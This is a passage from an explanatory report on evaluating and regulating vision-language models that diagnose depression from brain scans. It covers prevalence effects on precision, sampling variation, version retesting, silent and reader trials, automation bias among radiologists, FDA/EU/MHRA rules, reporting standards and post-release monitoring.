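The share of patients who have the disorder, called its prevalence, also changes what a positive result means. With the scan mention, plot and regional volumes, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a recall of 89.7% and a precision of 79.8% on FOR2107. These figures imply about 159 false positives among 1,071 controls, or a specificity of 85%. Precision at any other prevalence is

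precision = recall × prevalence / [recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table applies this to 1,000 patients. The first row has the same prevalence as FOR2107.

| Prevalence | Depressed, found | Depressed, missed | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.6% | 355 | 41 | 90 | 80% |
| 20% | 179 | 21 | 119 | 60% |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 134 | 40% |
| 5% | 45 | 5 | 141 | 24% |

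At a prevalence of 10%, most of the people the model labels depressed do not have depression. The same model's F1 falls from 0.85 to 0.56. Its accuracy is still 86%, but labelling nobody depressed would be 90% accurate.

Prevalence can also affect whether adding the scan data is worthwhile. In FOR2107, using the full inputs instead of the record alone identified 65 more depressed people and added 62 false positives, about one for each extra case. At a prevalence of 10%, it would identify about nine more cases per 1,000 patients and add 52 false positives. That is nearly six for each extra case, which a hospital could reasonably reject even if it accepted the ratio in FOR2107.

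These calculations assume that recall and specificity stay the same in the clinic, which is optimistic. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are depressed, 600 resemble the healthy controls, and 300 have another disorder that the model mistakes for depression half the time. The model would then produce about 239 false positives, and its precision would fall to 27%. Milder depression would probably lower recall as well. A hospital can use the formula to adjust for prevalence, but it can measure the effect of a different mix of patients only by testing the model on its own patients.

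### Random sampling

Vu and Balloccu used greedy decoding, which is the same as a temperature of zero. Many products use a higher temperature, T, so the model picks its words partly at random and a less probable label sometimes appears. With two labels, the chance of drawing a label with probability p is

p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

If a model gives "depressed" a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding returns that answer every time. Sampling at a temperature of 1 returns it in 60% of runs, so two runs on the same patient disagree 48% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, sampling returns "depressed" in 69% of runs.

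The effect of the scan mention on Qwen2.5-VL-3B would probably still appear if its answers were sampled. Its calibration results suggest that most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, both with the record alone and with the mention, so sampling would seldom change the label. Its probabilities were less extreme with the plot and volumes, so those answers would vary more. This applies only when the model gives the label first. If a model writes its reasoning before the diagnosis, a different word early on can lead to a different conclusion, so the evaluator has to generate the whole answer several times to measure the variation.

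### Retesting after an update

Every result is specific to a model version and its settings. Zhao and colleagues identify their comparison model as the GPT-5.4 version dated 5 March 2026, with medium reasoning effort, which is the level of detail an evaluator needs. The record should also include the full prompt, the temperature and the software that prepares the images. Open-weight systems need the same care because, even if the released model stays the same, a hospital may compress it to run on cheaper hardware or update the program that draws the brain slices.

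The hospital should keep a private set of patients for comparing versions. It first runs the current version twice to measure ordinary variation, then runs the new one. Suppose the two runs of the current version differ on 15 of 1,000 patients, and the new version differs from the current one on 90. If 55 right diagnoses become wrong and 35 wrong ones become right, accuracy falls by only two points, but 55 patients lose a correct diagnosis. If the agreed limit on such losses was 30 per 1,000, the hospital should keep the current version.

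The hospital can do that only if the old version is still available. The contract with a closed service should require notice of every change and a period in which both versions run. The hospital should also save the old version's answers, because it cannot recreate them after the company withdraws the model. Before using the update, the hospital should reset the diagnostic threshold and repeat the scan-mention and scan-swap tests.

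### What carries over and what needs a new test

| Finding | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A higher score after adding a scan does not prove that the model used it | Yes, to any model | A single clear counterexample is enough to refute the inference |
| The scan-mention and scan-swap tests | Yes, to open and closed models | They need only the final labels |
| The weak signal for depression in structural MRI | Largely, until a model does better from scans alone | It comes from the scans and the diagnostic labels, though larger training sets might reveal more |
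| The size of the scan-mention effect | No, retest | It varied in size and direction between models and between cohorts |
| The internal shift that accompanies the mention | No | Researchers measured it in one small model |
| How often a model describes missing images or erased lesions | No, retest the finished product | It depends on the model, the means of access and any added checks |
| Flip rates and abstention | No, retest with the product's own settings | Sampling, prompts and updates can all change them |
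| Recall and specificity from a case-control study | No, retest on consecutive patients | The study leaves out other disorders and many borderline cases |
| Precision, F1 and net benefit | No, recalculate and then retest | They depend on prevalence as well as on recall and specificity |
| Thresholds and calibration | No, reset after every change to the model or prompt | Either change can shift the probabilities for all patients |

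## Trials with clinicians and the rules for approval

All the tests described so far use stored cases, so they do not show whether the right scan reaches the model in a working hospital, whether clinicians make better decisions when they have its answer, or whether patients benefit. Hospitals can find out through a silent trial, a reader study and a supervised prospective trial. Only the prospective trial exposes patients to the model's mistakes, so it should come last.

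Few products go through all of this. Abulibdeh and colleagues at the University of Toronto looked for studies of 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025. HealthDay (2026) reports that they could link only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial and found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three.

### Running the model silently on live cases

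In a silent trial, the model processes new patients as they arrive, but the clinicians treating them do not see its output. *The silent trial* reports on a model for predicting obstruction in infants with swollen kidneys. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the balance of left and right kidneys and the image format had changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients.

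*DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a hospital's record system, reports that silent running can also reveal a badly chosen study group. Researchers sometimes exclude people using information that is not available at the time of the prediction, particularly in case-control studies. A depression model that does well on FOR2107 could therefore fail in a clinic, where nobody knows in advance which patients have no disorder.

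A silent trial can be short if the outcome appears quickly. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* covers 1,052 admissions over six months at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, for which the model predicted how long children would stay. Confirming a diagnosis takes more work. For depression, someone who has not seen the model's output has to interview each patient, and for mild cognitive impairment, it can take years to learn who develops dementia.

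The team should fix the model version, prompt and threshold, then include every eligible patient. Since nobody acts on the output, the team can also run each case without the scan and with another patient's scan, which repeats the swap test on ordinary patients. The main endpoints are sensitivity, specificity, AUC and the effect of the scan's content. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a cardiology review, recommends also measuring calibration, delays, missing data and how often patients fall outside the population the model supports. For a brain-scan model, the team should count how often the model receives the wrong scan or no scan.

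By the earlier calculation, estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within three points requires about 384 true cases. A clinic that sees 40 eligible patients a week, eight of whom have the disorder, would need 48 weeks to enroll that many.

The protocol also needs stopping rules. If the minimum acceptable sensitivity is 80%, the team could stop the trial when the model has found 33 or fewer of the first 50 true cases, because the 95% confidence interval then lies entirely below 80%. The team should pause it if the model describes a scan it did not receive. Someone outside the treating team has to review urgent findings, because it would be wrong to stay silent about a haemorrhage that the model flagged and the radiologist missed.

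Hospitals will have to write much of this protocol themselves. A review of silent trials found wide variation in how researchers run them and no clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

### When clinicians follow wrong advice

People often respond to concerns about a model's errors by saying that a doctor checks its output. This assumes that doctors notice the errors, which experiments can test. Several recent experiments in imaging have measured automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

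*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant trial. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 MRI scans of the brain's blood vessels. They read each scan twice, once with a commercial detection program and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half the scans, the program had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm. The radiologists did not know this, and before starting they saw five examples in which the program was right.

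The table shows how often they rated an aneurysm as "certainly not present" at the places where the program gave a false alarm.

| Radiologists | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 7 of 30 (23.3%) |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |

The inexperienced radiologists also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of these false findings, up from nine. The program raised their sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although that drop could be due to chance in such a small study. A hospital that looked only at sensitivity would have seen a large benefit and missed the extra scans they recommended.

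The study had three radiologists in each group, too few to establish that specialists are immune. Kim and colleagues also chose the cases because the program had raised false alarms in them, so the results are weak evidence about what happens when it overlooks an aneurysm.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which experience gave less protection against wrong suggestions. The 27 radiologists received suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of correct ratings among inexperienced readers was 79.7% when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

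Warning clinicians that a system is unreliable may not stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians, including experts, did so despite such a warning. Asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the output might work better. Kim and colleagues did not test this order, and had their radiologists look at the program's marks first.

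Bad advice can also change treatment without changing the diagnosis. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists received wrong risk estimates for breast images. They changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate in 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly.

Average accuracy can hide the harm from wrong AI feedback. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, feedback on X-rays raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). If people responded the same way to an AI that was right only 30% of the time, their average accuracy would still rise (0.3 × 13.4 − 0.7 × 4.8 = +0.7).

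A model's diagnosis is harder still to check when it diagnoses depression from a scan. A radiologist who doubts a reported aneurysm can look at the artery, but a psychiatrist can check a label of depression only against the patient's record. If the model also got its label from the record, the label and the record will tend to agree, and the psychiatrist may mistake that agreement for independent evidence from the scan.

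### Designing a reader study

In a reader study, clinicians diagnose the same cases with and without the model. The participants should be the kinds of clinicians who will use the product, including trainees if they will have access. Each participant diagnoses every case three times in random order, at least four weeks apart, always with the record and scan available:

1. Without the model.
2. With the model's answer based on the record alone.
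3. With the model's answer based on the record and the scan.

Comparing the second and third conditions shows whether giving the model the scan helps clinicians. A comparison of clinicians with and without the model could not show this, because the model's answers might help even if they were based only on the questionnaires.

The study needs enough cases in which the model is wrong, and a separate result for them. One useful endpoint is

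harmful reliance = right diagnoses that become wrong with wrong advice / diagnoses that were right without the model

with both counts limited to cases in which the model is wrong. If a clinician gets 80 of 100 such cases right alone and 24 of those 80 become wrong with the advice, harmful reliance is 30%. The study should also report how many wrong diagnoses the model corrects, how treatment decisions change and how long each case takes. The analysis has to allow for differences among clinicians as well as among cases. Kim and colleagues' 360 readings, for example, came from only nine people and 20 scans.

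A reader study on stored cases puts no patient at risk, so it can run to its planned size. Its protocol should set a limit that the results must meet before testing goes further, for example that the upper end of the confidence interval for harmful reliance must be below 10%. If the results don't meet the limit, the developer should change how the product presents its answers and repeat the study with new cases.

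### A supervised prospective trial

The first live use should be small, with a few trained clinicians and a specialist who confirms every diagnosis before treatment starts. If this goes well, a randomised trial can follow. It is usually better to randomise clinicians or clinics than patients, because a doctor who uses the model for some patients may think differently about the others. Clinicians in the model group should record their own diagnosis before they see the model's answer.

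A suitable main endpoint is the share of patients with the right diagnosis after six months, according to experts who do not know which group each patient was in. The trial should also record delays in treatment, wrong treatment, missed treatable causes, extra scans and patients' symptoms. For a gain from p₁ to p₂, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about

n per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

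Detecting a rise from 70% to 76% would take about 855 patients per group. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so a trial that randomises clinicians needs more patients. With m patients per clinician and a correlation of ρ between their results, the number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 40 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.02, the trial would need about 1,520 patients per group.

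An independent safety committee should be able to stop the trial. It should halt recruitment if the model's advice probably contributed to a death or permanent injury, or if the number of lost diagnoses passes the agreed limit. Stopping early for success needs a stricter standard, because checking the results five times at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 14% chance of a false positive. A common solution is to require a p-value below 0.001 at every check before the last.

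A randomised trial can be weak evidence. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* cites a review of 39 randomised trials of AI tools, of which 76.9% favoured the AI. Most took place at a single centre, and only 20.5% had a low risk of bias. For Neuro-VL, Zhao and colleagues say a study with clinicians is under way and a prospective evaluation will follow.

### United States law

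Software that analyses a medical image to help diagnose a patient is a medical device under US law. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, but not software that analyses images. Many imaging products reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the developer to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of product can use the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate, while the highest-risk products need full premarket approval.

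The FDA's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a draft. It covers data, risks, the user interface and the documents that developers submit, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*. The FDA's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include finalising this guidance and drafting guidance on generative AI, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

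Guidance on planned changes is already final. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a developer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the developer can make the changes in it without a new application for each one. A plan for a vision-language model should include running the scan-mention and scan-swap tests after every change.

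In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, according to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page. The agency proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer are. Developers would have to test the finished device even if another company built the underlying model, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

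The paper also lists five ways to confirm laboratory results, including silent deployment and prospective studies. The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the ten areas laboratory tests would cover. These include robustness to rewording and input order, but none is specifically about removing or swapping the scan.

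No FDA rule specifically requires evidence that a model's answer depends on the scan. The developer must support the product's stated use, so a reviewer could ask for such evidence if the product claims to diagnose from MRI. But a model that gets its accuracy from the record might pass if the reviewer looks only at the combined score.

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. However, Innolitics cites the December 2025 clearance of an UpDoc product that includes a language model. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational system built around a fixed protocol, which may be why the FDA does not count it as generative AI. The product follows up with patients between visits, so its clearance is not evidence that a model can diagnose from brain scans.

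Some imaging products come closer. The FDA has cleared chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, according to Hall's *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (2026). But this software detects and locates abnormalities, which does not require a language model. Aidoc's First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports, has an FDA breakthrough designation, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). In November 2026, Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own report-drafting software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives a company faster review and more contact with the FDA, but does not allow it to sell the product.

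### European and British law

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that supplies information for diagnosis is at least a class IIa device. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. For all of these classes, a notified body, which is an independent organisation that checks devices before sale, must assess the software. Under certain conditions, hospitals can build devices for their own use without this assessment, which matters because university groups propose many of the vision-language models for brain scans.

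Under EU guidance, developers of medical software should provide evidence that the output is associated with the condition, that the software processes its input correctly and that it works for the intended patients. A developer claiming to detect depression from structural MRI would struggle to show the first of these. The guidance does not require a scan swap, however, so a developer could try to satisfy it with results obtained using the scan and the patient's record together.

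The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including medical devices that a notified body must assess. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include diagnostic models. The European Commission has proposed making the duties apply less directly to medical devices, so developers should check the law again before then.

The high-risk duties cover data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight, but do not specifically cover whether an answer depends on the scan. The Act also requires that the people overseeing a system can remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, because warnings did not stop clinicians from following wrong advice in the chest X-ray research.

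In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The regulations require evidence of safety and performance but contain no specific test of whether a model uses the scan. In the MHRA's AI Airlock programme, developers and the regulator work through the problems of testing AI devices. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that the MHRA was still working on a framework better suited to generative AI in October 2026.

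Since none of these systems requires the test by name, a hospital should put it in its purchasing contract.

### Reporting standards

Reporting standards tell researchers what to include when they publish a study. Different standards apply at different stages.

| Standard | Type of study | Main information required |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy | Sources of the cases and labels, how researchers divided the data, the model version, counts of right and wrong diagnoses, and possible bias |
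| TRIPOD-LLM | Development or testing of a language model | Model version, training data, prompts and settings, and how people judged the answers |
| DECIDE-AI | First small-scale live use | Who used the system, how it fitted into their work, errors, safety problems and how often users rejected its advice |
| SPIRIT-AI | Protocol for a randomised trial | The planned version, its inputs, the skills users need and how the team will handle errors |
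| CONSORT-AI | Results of a randomised trial | The version used, how the team handled poor or missing inputs, how clinicians used the output, and an analysis of errors |

Following a standard makes a study easier to judge but doesn't guarantee that it is good. None of these standards requires a text-only comparison or a scan swap, so a team could report every item for a model that ignores the scan. Authors should add both tests to the protocol before the study begins.

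### Monitoring after release

A model can get worse after release because the patients, scanners or software change. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA noted in a request for public comment that retrospective tests are not designed to predict how a device will behave in practice. In its 2026 discussion paper, the agency suggests repeating the original tests periodically, having independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for changes in performance.

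Some changes are visible without knowing the right diagnoses. Suppose a model normally labels 25% of patients positive and a hospital runs it on 400 patients a month. Random variation has a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) = 2.2 percentage points

so a monthly share below 18.5% or above 31.5%, three standard errors from normal, should trigger an investigation. The hospital should also track missing scans, "unsure" answers and how often clinicians reject the model's diagnosis.

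These figures don't measure whether the diagnoses are right, and comparing the diagnoses with the record can mislead once clinicians use the model. If doctors follow its wrong advice, the wrong diagnosis enters the record and counts as agreement. The hospital therefore needs an independent clinician to diagnose a random sample of patients without seeing the model's answer or the recorded diagnosis. For some of these patients, the hospital should also run the model in the background without the scan and with a swapped scan, because a model can come to rely more on the record without losing accuracy, for example after the hospital adds a new questionnaire.

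The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies prepare FDA applications, supports the idea because a trial tests one version at one time, whereas monitoring can detect unexpected failures. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) says the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade.

The exchange is a poor one for diagnosing depression or predicting dementia, because errors may take months or years to appear, and clinicians may have acted on them by then. A scan swap before release can show much sooner that a model does not use the scan.

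There is also little evidence that hospitals monitor models well. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in use, found few direct studies of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well but do not always do so. Before release, the hospital should name someone who can switch the model off without the vendor's consent, and make sure clinicians can still diagnose patients without it.
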